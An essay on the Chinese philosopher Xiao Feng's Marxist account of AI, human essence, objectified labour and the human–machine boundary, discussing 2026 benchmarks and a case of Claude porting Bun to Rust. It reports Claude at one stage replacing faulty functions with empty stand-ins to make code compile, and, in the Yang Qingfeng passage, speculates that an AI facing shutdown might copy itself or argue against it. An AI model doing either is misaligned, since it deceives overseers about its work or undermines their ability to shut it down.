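# Xiao Feng on artificial intelligence, human nature and the human–machine boundary

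## Who is Xiao Feng, and what does he mean by human nature?

Xiao Feng (肖峰, born 1956) is a Chinese philosopher of information technology. In papers on artificial intelligence and human nature from 2019 onwards, he uses Karl Marx's account of labour to ask whether machines can have the capacities that make people human, where the person ends and the tool begins, and whether intelligent machines diminish people or free them. He regards an AI system as human ability that people have built into a thing, much as they built a substitute for muscle into the steam engine. He argues that its effect on people depends on how they use it and who owns it.

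### Main texts and career

Xiao's main texts on these questions, with one earlier piece that shows where he started, are as follows.

- 2015: In slides for a conference in Vienna, *Many “-isms” about information*, Xiao separated four English coinages (informationalism, informatism, informationism and informatilism) and asked which of the doctrines behind them a philosopher could accept.
- 2019: Xiao, in *《资本论》的机器观对理解人工智能应用的多重启示* ("What the view of machines in *Capital* suggests about the use of AI"), compares AI with the factory machine and argues that both outdo people only in separate functions.
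- 2021: Xiao (2021), in *从机器悖论到智能悖论* ("From the machine paradox to the intelligence paradox"), explains why a technology that ought to enrich and free people does the reverse under capitalism.
- 2022: With Du Qiaoling, he published *人工智能关联的共产主义趋向探析* (2022), on AI and a tendency towards communism.
- 2022: An English paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the New Issue of Cognitive Subject* (2022), takes up the question of whether humankind is still the only knower, and concludes that people can keep that position for themselves.
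- 2024: *大模型的理解力之争与理解观新叙事* (2024), probably by the same man, proposes a broader idea of understanding to settle whether large models understand (a large model is a neural network with very many parameters, trained on vast data, such as those behind chatbots).
- 2024: Xiao (2024), in *基于马克思对象化劳动理论的人工智能大模型探究* ("Large AI models in the light of Marx's theory of objectified labour"), describes the large model as past human work in a new form, and finds the border between that past work and the user's present work becoming blurred.

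According to the author notes to these papers, Xiao was in 2019 a professor at both the School of Marxism of Jiangxi Normal University, in Nanchang, and the China Youth University of Political Studies, which he had also given as his affiliation in Vienna. The 2021 note lists only Jiangxi Normal University. By the spring of 2024 he was at the School of Marxism of South China University of Technology, in Guangzhou. The January 2024 paper on understanding lists a 肖峰 at Shanghai University and gives no birth year, so his authorship of it is probable but not certain.

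Two state-funded projects supported the 2019 paper. The Ministry of Education funded one on the philosophy of AI, and the National Social Science Fund funded one on contemporary epistemology (the theory of knowledge) from the perspective of the philosophy of information technology. The same fund supported the 2021 paper with another grant, for a philosophical study of brain–computer interfaces.

In his arguments, Xiao uses but does not define the phrase 人的本质 ("human essence"), the Chinese Marxist term for what English speakers would usually call human nature. The phrase appears in none of the seven titles. In 2019 he describes freely chosen work in a communist society as better fitting human essence. In a section of his 2024 paper, he discusses the large model as an embodiment of human "essential powers". His meaning has to be worked out from the ideas he takes from Marx.

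### What Xiao takes from Marx

Wang Youqiang, Kang Xuan and Xiong Jiayue, in *Marx’s Thoughts on Human Essence and Its Realistic Significance* (2023), trace how Marx's view of **human essence** changed in his early writings. As a student influenced by Hegel's followers, Marx placed the essence of humanity in self-consciousness. In the manuscripts of 1844 he placed it in labour, by which he meant free, conscious and creative activity. A little later, in the *Theses on Feuerbach*, he called it the sum of all social relations.

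The later formula fills out the earlier one by adding that people always produce in some historical arrangement with others. A carpenter making a table with a saw illustrates both the productive and the social halves of human essence. She has a purpose before she starts, and she can change the plan when a board turns out to be warped. A beaver also cuts wood, but it builds to the pattern of its own species, whereas people, as Marx put it, can produce to the measure of any species. The carpenter's work is also social, since someone taught her the trade, someone felled and sold the timber, and someone will buy the table or already owns it. A guild craftsman and a factory hand may make the same cut with the same saw and still lead very different lives, because they stand in different relations to other people.

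The carpenter's **essential powers** are the abilities she draws on, such as her judgement of the wood, her steady hand and her capacity to imagine something that does not exist yet. In *Capital* Marx used the plainer term labour capacity, meaning all the physical and mental abilities that a living person uses to make something useful. In 2019 Xiao starts from this definition and matches one technology to the physical abilities and another to the mental ones. He coins the term "artificial physical ability" (人工体能) for what engines and machines do for muscle, which makes "artificial intelligence" the second step in a process that began with steam.

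Powers of this kind get into a thing through what Marx calls objectification. A carpenter's labour is movement while she works, and when she stops, its result remains as a property of the wood, which now has four legs and a flat top. Xiao describes this as a passage from a flowing state to a fixed one, in which the worker puts her purposes and skill as well as her strength into the object. The table is then evidence of what she can do. Marx called the products of industry an open book of human essential powers, and Xiao quotes the line with large models in mind.

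Work that has passed into a thing in this way is **objectified labour**, which Marx also called past or dead labour. **Living labour** is the work the carpenter is doing now, with her body and mind. The table and the saw are both objectified labour. A family eats at the table, while the saw goes back into production, carrying the work of the toolmaker who forged and sharpened it. Only living labour can put that past work to use, but the carpenter could hardly make the table without a saw. Xiao treats labour as a whole as the joint operation of living and objectified labour.

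Xiao accepts the theory of value that Marx attached to this distinction. Living labour creates new value, while objectified labour only passes on the value it already has. Suppose the timber contains three hours of earlier work, and the saw took twenty hours to make and wears out after a hundred tables. If the carpenter works for ten hours, the table contains 3 + 20/100 + 10 = 13.2 hours of labour. The saw contributes twelve minutes of this, however much it speeds up the job. Most economists outside the Marxist tradition reject this theory of value. But Xiao's account of human nature is based on the difference between work going on now and work stored in a tool, which does not depend on the theory.

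A saw also contains more than one toolmaker's effort. Generations of smiths and metallurgists worked out the best angle for its teeth and hardness for its steel, and hardly any carpenter could reconstruct what they knew. Marx called a society's accumulated knowledge and skill, especially as built into machines, the **general intellect** (一般智力). An automatic sawmill contains much more of it than a hand saw does. In a passage that Xiao quotes, Marx wrote that machines are organs of the human brain made by human hands. Xiao regards the large model as the present-day form of the general intellect because its makers train it on much of what people have written.

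**Alienation** is the condition in which people's own activity and products rule them like a foreign power. Suppose the carpenter now takes a job in a furniture factory. The tables she makes belong to the owner, as does her saw, which is now powered and runs at a speed somebody else has set. The more tables she makes, the more money the owner has for machines, and the more easily he can lengthen her day or do without her. Her work no longer affirms her. Xiao quotes Marx's 1844 list of such effects, which includes the worker becoming cheaper the more value he creates and duller as his labour becomes more ingenious.

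### Objectification without alienation

The carpenter objectifies her labour both in her own workshop and in the factory, but she is alienated only in the factory. Xiao's whole position depends on this difference between objectification and alienation.

If putting one's abilities into an external thing were already a way of losing them, even making a table would mean losing a little of them. Alienation would be as old as toolmaking and would last as long as people made anything. AI would be the worst case so far, because it puts abilities outside the body that had never left it before. No change in ownership or law could help, and the only remedy would be to stop building such things.

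Marx avoided this conclusion by making alienation depend on something more than production. Wang Youqiang, Kang and Xiong explain this by contrasting two forms of labour. Productive labour in the general sense is a relation between people and nature, and it exists in every society. Alienated labour comes from the relations among people, above all from the fact that the product does not belong to the producer. It is specific to a particular stage of history, so it can end.

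Objectification also has a positive side. By making things, people find out what they are capable of and show it to others. Their powers become real in being used, and the product confirms them. Wang Shuixing (2022), a colleague of Xiao's at Jiangxi Normal University, builds on this idea in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”*, arguing that AI is a "new confirmation" of human essence, not a "new alienation", and that the social root of alienation through AI is the capitalist use of AI. Xiao likewise called the large model a confirmation of people's essential powers in 2024.

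In *Capital*, Marx draws this distinction between the machine itself and its capitalist use, in a passage that Xiao quotes in both 2019 and 2021. Marx writes that the machine itself shortens working time, lightens labour, is a human victory over the forces of nature and adds to the wealth of the producers. Its capitalist use lengthens the working day, makes labour more intense, subjects people to those forces and turns the producers into paupers. Early factory workers smashed machines because they had not learned to tell the two apart. Xiao thinks that people who fear AI itself repeat this mistake, and that they would do better to examine what capital develops it for. Wang Yaqi (2026), in *基于马克思的“机器体系”叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系*, starts from the same double reading, that the machine system is general intellect in material form and is used both to advance production and to exploit workers.

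Xiao's own papers show that a thing is harder to separate from its use than these contrasts suggest. Factory workers have to follow the rhythm of the machine. In 2019 Xiao attributes this to the fixed and rigid way machines operate, and he finds the same problem in an automatic ticket gate, whose users must do exactly what the gate requires or stay outside. Two years later he attributes the workers' situation to private ownership, which leads to a way of working centred on the machine instead of the person. If ownership is the cause, a carpenter who owns her powered saw should be free of the problem. But if rigidity is the cause, she still has to feed the timber at a speed the blade can take, and some of the problem would remain without private ownership. Xiao does not choose between the two explanations. He could reply that the carpenter can at least switch the saw off or buy a slower one,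 which the factory worker cannot do. That reply is fair for the saw, but it works less well for a technology that no single user could own or redesign.

### Why human essence is not a list of abilities

On the view that Xiao takes from Marx, it is a mistake to start from a list of what people can do (calculate, remember, speak, plan, invent) when asking whether AI threatens human nature. People commonly make such a list and cross off each item as a machine masters it.

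On this view, human essence is an activity people carry out together, and abilities belong to it as parts of that activity. A saw cuts wood far better than a hand can, but no one thinks using one makes a carpenter less human. The saw's ability comes from the people who designed and made it, so an ability that seems to have passed from humans to a tool is still human in another form. Xiao says much the same of large models, which he calls a mirror of the people who made them.

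The list would change over time anyway. The body's capacity for work is limited, and Xiao describes human history as a continuous effort to increase it through technology. New tools also bring new abilities. A carpenter with a fine saw, for example, learns to cut joints that nobody would have thought of with an axe. What counts as work can also change. Xiao expects a communist society to include study, play, exercise and the creation of knowledge, since all of them would help people develop freely.

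Readers of Marx disagree about whether anything in human essence stays the same. Wang Youqiang, Kang and Xiong cite Vernon Venable for the view that Marx thought human nature infinitely plastic, and Norman Geras for the view that he thought some of it permanent. Their own reading lies between the two. They hold that Marx's definitions of human nature changed, but that all of them reflected a concern with freedom. Xiao needs something like this middle reading, because if human essence could become anything, no use of AI could damage it, and he would have no standard for criticizing capitalism. His argument requires free and conscious activity to stay constant while particular skills change over history.

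Because Xiao counts any ability a machine displays as human ability in objectified form, no test score could show that machines had acquired human essence. His claim is compatible with any score, so we learn little from it about what the machines are like. A machine that produced things for its own purposes and took part in social relations as one of the parties would be a more serious challenge. In Marx's vocabulary, it would then be a subject (主体), one who knows and acts, rather than an object that others know and use.

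## Can machines have the capacities that make people human?

Whether a machine could be a subject depends partly on what it can do. In 2019, Xiao argued that AI works by the same method as the factory machine and therefore has the same limits. He thinks readers who understand this have no reason to treat AI as superhuman.

### From muscle to mind

Marx divided a fully developed machine into a motor that supplies power, a transmission that passes it on, and a working machine that acts on the material. The motor provides what Xiao calls artificial physical ability. People need it because their muscles are weak and slow. Marx added that people are bad at uniform, continuous movement, and that they can handle only as many tools at once as their organs allow. A carpenter pushes one saw at a time and has to rest, while a steam engine can drive a frame of blades all day.

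Xiao gives AI the same kind of origin. People build computers to do calculation and other monotonous information work because they are slow and error-prone at it themselves. He says the computer chip is the core technology of information civilization, as the steam engine was of industrial civilization, because each better chip raises the level of AI.

### One device, one job

A factory designer breaks a craftsman's complex movements down into simple, uniform ones, assigns each to a separate tool, runs the tools fast and for long hours, and joins the results in a system of machines. Xiao sums up this method as breaking down, enhancing and combining (分解—增强—合成).

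He finds the same sequence in computing. Programmers break a complex task into steps that follow a fixed rule, or algorithm, and then into operations on 0s and 1s. The computer repeats these operations at great speed, without fatigue or changes of mood, and the program combines the answers to the parts into an answer to the whole problem. A route planner, for instance, can find the shortest roads between neighbouring towns and combine them into a route across the country.

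Xiao derives both the strength and the limit of AI from this method. A device has to outdo people at some narrow function, or there would be no reason to make it. But a machine made for one simplified operation can do only that operation. The AI of 2019 seemed to him to fit this pattern, with separate systems for recognizing images, translating and playing Go. People's advantage is that they can coordinate their movements and thoughts as a whole and adapt to the unexpected. He concludes that the fear of AI surpassing people overall has no more scientific basis than the fear that a single machine could surpass every human craft.

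The argument is weakest where it moves from factory machines to computers. A power saw has one job because its shape fixes its motion, whereas a computer can do a different job by running a different program. Xiao mentions the Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, as a description of mechanical procedure. Turing also showed in 1936 that one such machine can carry out any procedure that any other can, if it has the right instructions. The reduction to 0s and 1s, which Xiao treats as a likeness to the factory, is therefore part of what makes computers general. Simple parts don't imply a limited whole either, since the human brain is made of nerve cells that each do fairly simple things.

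Xiao weakens his own conclusion by adding that many AI devices joined in one system might show increasingly comprehensive intelligence, just as a system of machines can almost match a skilled hand. The limit would then apply to the single device, but the people he wants to reassure are worried about AI in general. He also first calls it technically impossible for AI to surpass human intelligence as a whole, but at the end of the same part he writes only that machines cannot *yet* do so. By 2024 he saw large models as pointing towards general AI.

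Later in the 2019 paper, Xiao writes that people may seem to obey machines, as at the ticket gate, but only people have subjectivity. In his view, people can understand machines, but machines cannot understand people. The rigid commands that devices required made this plausible in 2019. They are weaker evidence now that people can type an ordinary sentence into a chatbot and get a relevant answer, though a relevant answer does not prove understanding.

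### Who counts as a knower?

In the June 2022 English-language paper, Xiao turns from what machines do to whether they know anything. The paper lists him at Shanghai University, but he is very probably the same man, because its topic matches one of the grants that funded the 2019 paper.

Xiao says theorists of knowledge agree that humans are the only cognitive subjects, or knowers, and he thinks AI challenges that consensus. Suppose a program examines a scan and marks a tumour, and a doctor acts on the result. The program has gone from evidence to a conclusion, which is part of knowing, so it might count as a knower in this functional sense.

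Xiao does not give present AI that status because, he argues, it lacks the cognitive ability people have. He expects the meaning of humankind's position as knower to change as weak AI, which people build for particular tasks, develops into strong AI, which would have humanlike cognitive abilities. He made his judgement of "present" AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

For existing technology, Xiao considers it more important to ask how people and machines should divide cognitive work. He wants values to govern what is technically possible, rather than giving each task to whichever does it better. His starting principle is that people are the purpose, and he uses it to set the direction and limit of the powers that technology brings. In his view, information technology will then do what it is meant to do, and people will always be able to reserve the status of subject for themselves.

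The scan example shows why one might want to base the boundary on values. A program may be worse than a radiologist one year and better a few years later. If skill alone determined who did the work, the radiologist would then lose the task, and might later lose the choice of whom to scan and how much risk to accept for a treatment. The boundary would move whenever machines improved, but it could stay in place if it depended on whose purposes the work serves.

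Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, of Dalian University of Technology, draw a similar distinction in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”* (on the "possible" and the "ought" in AI development). They argue that people should not do everything that science makes possible, and that AI development should keep people useful, protect their natural instincts, avoid unfairness caused by technological gaps and keep culture stable. They suggest applying these principles through advance assessment, adaptive governance and reviews at each stage.

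### Three claims that are easily run together

Between them, Xiao's two papers contain three different claims:

- Capacity: machines cannot do what people do with their minds.
- Status: machines may do it, but they are not subjects, because they have no purposes of their own.
- Role: people should not give machines the position of subject, whatever the machines can do.

The 2019 argument about specialised devices supports only the capacity claim. The remark that machines cannot understand people belongs to the status claim. The 2022 paper concludes with the role claim, although its argument uses a statement about what present AI can do.

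Each claim needs its own kind of support. Test scores can refute the capacity claim, but they affect the status claim only if performance is enough to make something a subject. The role claim concerns what people ought to do, so it could be right even if the other two were wrong.

Yuan Wei, of Sun Yat-sen University, makes a related argument in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("AI: to rule or serve humankind?"). He argues that AI cannot engage in practice (实践), the Marxist term for purposeful human activity that changes the world, and infers that AI is not human and will never fully surpass people or rule them. The premise is about status, but the conclusion is partly about capacity, and the two are easily confused. A machine with no purposes of its own might still do every task better than people do.

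### Testing the capacity claim in late 2026

If Xiao was right in 2019, a single system should do well in one narrow field and badly elsewhere. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in eleven areas of theoretical physics, from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. They gave the problems, without hints, to AI agents, which are large models connected to software for searching the web and running code.

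The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 answers right for an average of under three dollars each. No agent solved the remaining problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve and involved some wordplay. In several other cases, the researchers at first marked the best agent wrong, then found errors in the experts' own solutions.

An agent of this kind partly fits Xiao's idea of a combined system, since it has tools attached. But one model handled all eleven areas, so the generality does not come from joining an image recognizer to a translator and a Go program. The model still solved 46 problems when the researchers switched off web search and left it only its local tools. Each agent attempted the set once, so a few points either way may be chance, but a difference that small would not be enough to support the view that one device does one job.

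Xiao could reply that calculation is a narrow function, the kind at which he expected machines to win. For him, ordinary tasks that call for flexibility are a better test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that are simple for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When the researchers required sixteen correct answers per group, four for each variant, the average for these models fell to 85.8%.

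Much of this fall occurs because small error rates add up over many attempts. A model that fails one question in a group is only slightly more likely than chance to fail the others, so it usually has the ability but does not apply it every time. On average across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, and half from questions that it got right on only some attempts.

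People make mistakes on these questions too. Kelly and colleagues kept only groups whose original question was solved by at least three of four human raters and missed by at least one of five earlier models. Even so, individual raters got 90.8% right on the original questions. Nobody tested the raters for consistency over sixteen answers. But if a person has a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly, and errors are independent, the chance of getting four right in a row is 0.908⁴, or about 68%. For a model that is right 97% of the time, the same calculation gives about 89%. The drop under repetition is therefore not evidence that people are more reliable.

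About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving images, mostly from misjudging positions and miscounting objects. Across 19 kinds of task, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but they easily counted objects, which models found hard. Neither people nor models did better at everything, so whether AI surpasses people "as a whole", in Xiao's phrase, depends on how much weight one gives to each ability.

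Some of the failures resemble the weakness Xiao had in mind. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. Yet three of four human raters made a similar mistake, naming a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. In physics, Chandra and colleagues report that agents are not good at switching to a related, simpler problem when the original is too hard, and that they lack physicists' "taste" in choosing problems. The researchers say these are impressions from working with agents that they could not quantify, and they make no prediction from them about future AI.

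The capacity claim therefore fails as Xiao stated it in 2019. Machines still fall short in vision, steadiness and the choice of problems, but his argument from how machines work gives no reason to expect these gaps to last. Neither test involved a body, so neither bears on his remark that machines cannot match people's combined skill of mind and hand.

### Doing the work without being a subject

None of this shows that GPT-6 Astra wanted to know the answers. Physicists chose the problems and had a use for the results. *论人机混合认知系统中人工智能的认知地位* ("The Cognitive Status of AI", 2026) defends the status claim in a way that allows for such performance. It draws on extended cognition, the theory that a person's thinking can extend into outside things such as a notebook. On this view, AI can be a working part of a joint system, while the person keeps the authority to call the thinking their own. The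 AI's standing depends on how much agency people hand over to it.

Cheng Guangyun (2019), in *From A Man-Machine Relationship to Inter Human Relations*, would draw the human–machine boundary differently. He wants to define the human by function instead of essence, because only a functional definition could include a new species of robot. AI so far imitates the functions of human thinking and not the structure of the brain, but a functional definition would not exclude it for that reason. He argues that if "uncontrolled" robots appear, people's relations with them will be relations between different kinds of humans, and that human supremacy is not self-evident.

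Xiao's Marxist view of human essence rules out this move because it credits a machine's abilities to people. Cheng's view has the advantage that evidence could settle more of the question, but it risks counting anything that performs well as human. Cheng seems to guard against this with the word "uncontrolled", which presumably means robots that nobody directs. An agent that solves the physics problems it is given would not qualify, so the 2026 results do not prove that a new subject exists, even by Cheng's definition.

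In 2019, Xiao regarded AI as a more advanced machine, but still essentially a machine. Yang Qingfeng, of Fudan University, disputes the continuity that Xiao assumes in comparing AI with the steam engine. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), Yang criticizes the picture of AI as a tool that keeps improving until it becomes superintelligent. He sees breaks where a tool becomes an agent, where a superintelligent agent becomes a subject of knowledge, and where its existence changes the human way of existing.

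Yang's main example of the change from tool to agent is RT-2, a robot controller that Google DeepMind trained on robot movements together with images and text from the internet. It can work out which object would serve as an improvised hammer, and Yang takes such abilities as a sign of some degree of subjectivity. These abilities are good evidence against the idea that each device does one job. But someone still told the robot to find a hammer, so the example shows flexibility in how it carries out a task, but not that it has purposes of its own.

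Yang writes that people can throw away a broken tool without owing it an explanation, but a superintelligent agent facing shutdown might freeze in fear, copy itself or try to talk them out of it. Such behaviour would be stronger evidence of human capacities than any examination score, although a system could also learn it by imitating human texts. Yang describes his essay as philosophical speculation about the future, and it does not settle the claim about status for the systems of 2026.

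He also points out that "AI is an assistant" is a claim about how things ought to be, not how they are. The same applies to Xiao's conclusion that people can reserve the status of subject for themselves. If a machine did come to know and act for purposes of its own, withholding that status would not change the fact, and whether people could still enforce their decision would depend on their control over the machine.

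Xiao's principle also does not require people to be the only subjects. Yang thinks an AI that was a subject could still treat people as the purpose, and could even switch itself off for their sake. The principle better supports a narrower form of the role claim, that people should continue to decide what cognitive work is for. Physicists now set the direction of research partly because agents do it badly. If later agents did it well, physicists who wanted to keep that role would need a reason based on values, such as the one Xiao offers.

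## Where does the person end and the machine begin?

The physicists who set problems for GPT-6 Astra could say exactly which part of the work was theirs, but this is harder in everyday use. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter, changes the request twice and rewrites the ending may not be able to say who wrote what. In his 2024 paper, Xiao treats this as a question about labour. He asks how much of the result is living labour, which the user is doing now, and how much is objectified labour, which other people did earlier and is stored in the model.

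### The large model as stored work

Xiao begins by treating the model as a product of past labour, including that of the people who designed, trained and adjusted it, labelled its data and made its chips. Users also contribute, since their conversations can go into later training. The model is both a product and a tool, because people normally consume it by working with it. Xiao calls it a "midwife" for new ideas, because an answer may suggest a connection that the user had missed.

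Xiao's description of the model as general intellect helps explain why it saves so much time. Marx observed that reproducing a scientific result takes far less labour than finding it. A student can learn in an afternoon a proof that took years to discover, and the user of a model can apply it without learning it at all. Xiao compares this to having an army of experts behind one person. This is also why he calls the model a mirror that displays human essential powers outside any human body.

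He then describes how the model differs from ordinary objectified labour. People want a service from it, and they pay for answers without caring which servers produce them. It is also digital, so its owners can copy it and run it in many places without rebuilding it, although it still needs chips and electricity.

Xiao adds that, unlike a saw, which only wears out, the model learns. He credits it with continual self-learning and self-evolution, which is hard to reconcile with his point that its structure and parameters stop changing once training ends, making it as static as other dead labour. Both claims can be true if one includes the people who collect users' conversations and train the next version. Xiao accepts this near the end of the paper, where he writes that self-learning still needs people to supply data, a suitable environment and guidance. Much of the model's apparent life is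 therefore the living labour of the people who keep retraining it.

### Why the two kinds of labour blur

For Xiao, the most important departure is the blurring of the line between the model's stored labour and the user's living labour. One of his reasons is that authorship is shared. A generated text depends on both the model and the user's question, instructions and context, and different instructions would have produced a different text. He concludes that the two contributions are getting harder to tell apart.

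This is also true of much older tools. When a carpenter planes a board, nobody can say how much of the smoothness came from the blade and how much from her hands, since neither would have smoothed the board alone. But two contributions can be inseparable in the product and still differ in kind, so this doesn't make the blade living labour.

Xiao's argument from dialogue is stronger because it concerns what the model does. A teacher explaining something in person does living labour, while a textbook contains only objectified labour. A model can respond to a particular student's mistake, as a teacher would, though no teacher is at work at that moment. Xiao therefore places it between the two (居间性), and compares talking with it to meeting earlier knowledge workers who have come back to life in digital form.

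However, activity is not living labour just because it is happening now. A steam engine runs while the carpenter rests, and Marx still counted its work as past labour in operation. The model's activity would be living labour only if the model were a worker.

Xiao expects that models will learn well enough to become agents with some autonomy, and he says one could regard such a model as a "new subject" (新型主体) doing living labour. Even the models of 2024 seemed to him to have gone beyond dead labour, and he describes their flexible replies as more like "silicon-based labour" (硅基劳动). For readers who doubt that a model works independently, he offers a weaker description, in which the person and the model form a "hybrid subject" (混合主体), a single working unit that merges the two kinds of labour. In 2019 he had held that only people were subjects.

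### Implants and exoskeletons

Tools have long extended the body, and Xiao thinks large models extend the mind in a similar way. He imagines future people with a model implanted in the brain or body as a tiny chip, and asks whether such a "cyber-person" (赛博人) would be doing living or objectified labour. He answers that the two would be interwoven, just as nobody can separate the muscle's work from the machine's when a worker lifts something in a powered exoskeleton.

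An engineer could separate the wearer's effort from the motors'. If a load takes 400 newtons to lift and the motors supply 300, the wearer supplies the other 100. Thinking has no comparable unit, so the shares would be harder to measure with an implanted chip, as they already are with a chatbot on a screen. Moving a device inside the body does not change the kind of labour stored in it. A carpenter with an artificial hip does living labour when she walks across the workshop, and the hip still contains the past labour of its makers.

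An implant might change what a person notices. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer can reject it, but if a chip's suggestion felt like her own idea, she might never get the chance to ask whether she agreed with it. Xiao's analysis deals with how much of the work the person and the machine each do, so it does not cover this problem, which is about her control over her own thinking.

Xiao has also written about brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a machine. Tan Yong (2024), in *对脑机接口技术引发“主体消失”的哲学分析* (on these interfaces and the "disappearance of the subject"), cites a 2022 article by Xiao for the view that the interfaces can both repair and enhance cognition, and so may bring about a "new evolution of the knowing subject". Tan takes several cases from a 2023 survey by Xiao. Juliano Pinto, who was paralysed, made the first kick of the 2014 World Cup in a brain-controlled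 exoskeleton. Cathy Hutchinson, also paralysed, used a robot arm to pick things up and feed herself.

Pinto's kick is a useful comparison with Xiao's worker in the exoskeleton. Pinto intended the kick and the machine moved his leg, so their contributions are easy to tell apart. The kick was still clearly Pinto's, which shows that a machine can do all the physical work in an action without being the one who acts.

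Tan is more worried than Xiao about where this technology leads, and draws on Hegel, Foucault and Slavoj Žižek to describe three ways the human subject might disappear. The one based on Žižek is most relevant to the boundary of the person. If thoughts could directly act on the world and connect with other minds, the gap between a person's inner life and outside reality would collapse. Žižek thinks an "empty" subject would survive this, but Tan replies that a subject without its rich inner life would no longer be human. Tan presents all three scenarios as theoretical possibilities, not forecasts.

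Xiao and Tan differ over what makes someone a subject. If a subject is only someone who knows and acts, a better connection to machines makes the subject more powerful. But if being a subject also requires a private inner life, the same connection could make someone more capable and less of a person.

### A post-humanist way to keep the distinction

Post-humanists reject the idea of a fixed human essence and regard technology as part of what people are. Zhang Zhipeng, of Fudan University, tries to give this view a Marxist basis in *We Have Always Been Post-Human* (2023). Zhang objects to the claim that people and technology shape each other, because it assumes that both existed beforehand. Zhang argues that "objective activity", a term from Marx's 1844 manuscripts, comes first, and that both people and technical objects emerge from it.

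People still differ from objects because they understand this activity, reflect on it and consciously change it, while objects merely have a place in it. Zhang accepts that a machine able to do all this as people do would count as human, but judged that the machines of 2023 could not.

This test gives clearer answers than Xiao's talk of blurring. The result depends on who understands the activity and can redirect it, not on whether a chip is inside the skull or on a desk, or whether anyone can divide the finished text between person and machine. Flexible conversation alone would not pass the test, so Zhang would have reason to reject the term "silicon-based labour" for the models Xiao describes.

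Zhang also has a political reason for caution. Some political economists held that animals and machines produce value, as workers do. Marx objected that this denies the special role of living labour and so helps to justify capitalists keeping the surplus that workers create.

### New subject or dead thing?

In his conclusion, Xiao writes that however much knowledge and ability a model contains, it is a "dead thing" (死物), without value or meaning, until people use it. This does not fit well with his remarks about a new subject, because a subject does not become a dead thing when nobody is using it. A carpenter between jobs, for example, is still a carpenter and has plans of her own.

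Xiao applies the phrase "silicon-based labour" to models that already existed, so the passages are hard to reconcile by treating today's model as a tool and tomorrow's as a subject. The idea of a hybrid subject might reconcile them, since the person and model together could be a subject even if the model alone is not. But it is then unclear what the term adds. If all the purposes come from the person, a carpenter with her saw is also a hybrid subject, and if some come from the model, the model is not a dead thing.

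A software project from 2026 shows what such a unit can look like. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run and test JavaScript code. He was tired of its crashes and memory leaks, many of which came from mistakes that the programming language Rust can prevent. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

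He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to match patterns in the two languages, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. For each piece, one copy of Claude wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another fixed them. At the peak, about 64 copies running at once produced some 1,300 lines a minute.

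Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring this process. When something went wrong, he had the instructions changed instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when told to make the code compile, Claude at one stage replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. He merged the new version once it passed Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks. The port introduced 19 known faults, all of which have since been fixed.

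Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. He has an interest in the product, but even if his figure is five times too high, the 11 days replaced about seven months of one person's work.

The case supports part of what Xiao says about the dead thing. Sumner had the problem, chose the language, decided what would count as success and accepted the result. But "use" no longer means that a person asks for each answer. It can now mean setting up a process and checking what comes out. Between two and three o'clock one morning, the copies of Claude recorded 306 sets of changes, far more than anyone could have requested one by one. Since then, an automatic tester has been sending Claude the bugs it finds, and Claude proposes repairs for people to review.

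The project also goes against Xiao's expectation that more capable models will blur the line further. The guide came out of a long conversation, so it is fair to call its authorship shared. That description fits the code poorly, because Claude wrote it to a specification while Sumner supervised. As the model took over more of the task, it became easier to say who had done what, even if person and model formed a hybrid subject.

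### What the classification does to value

Whether a model's work is living or objectified labour makes a large difference to Marx's accounting. Suppose that writing a report takes a person 10 hours alone. With a model she needs 2 hours, and the tool passes on half an hour of the past labour stored in it. Leaving out her other equipment, the possible totals are:

| How the report is made | Calculation | Value in hours of labour |
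|---|---|---|
| By the person alone | 10 | 10 |
| With the model as a tool | 2 + 0.5 | 2.5 |
| With the model as a worker | 2 + 8 + 0.5 | 10.5 |

Marx measures value by the labour time normally needed in a society, so the fall to 2.5 happens only once most people in the trade use models. The choice between the last two rows also affects who has a claim on the result. Suppose the writer's wage is worth one hour of labour. If the model is a tool, she creates two hours of new value and her employer keeps one. If it is a worker, she and the model create ten hours and the employer keeps nine, eight of which come from the unpaid model.

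The figure of eight hours is doubtful because it measures the time the person saved, and the model may have run for only a minute. If saved time counted as living labour, a power saw that spared a carpenter eight hours of sawing would also create eight hours of value. Treating the model differently would require a separate reason to regard it as a worker.

Xiao accepts that only living labour creates new value, but he does not say whether silicon-based labour would create any. He should accept the total of 10.5 if he means "silicon-based labour" literally, and can keep the total of 2.5 only if the term is a metaphor.

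Yu Tianyu (2025), of Jilin University, defends the lower figure in *人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思* (on Marx's labour theory of value and the challenge of AI). Yu relies on Marx's distinction between concrete labour, the particular activity that makes a useful thing, and abstract labour, the expenditure of human labour power in general, which creates value. AI changes the concrete labour, so people who once made things now manage the systems that make them, but abstract labour continues in this new form. Sumner's 11 days of supervision fit this description well.

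Yu also argues that a firm with no workers could still make a profit, because competition between capitals gives it a share of the surplus that workers create elsewhere. But if AI did all production, there would be no wage labour to exploit and no wages to buy the goods. Yu argues that capitalism would then collapse, because AI can replace people as producers but not as consumers, and the labour theory of value would have served its historical purpose.

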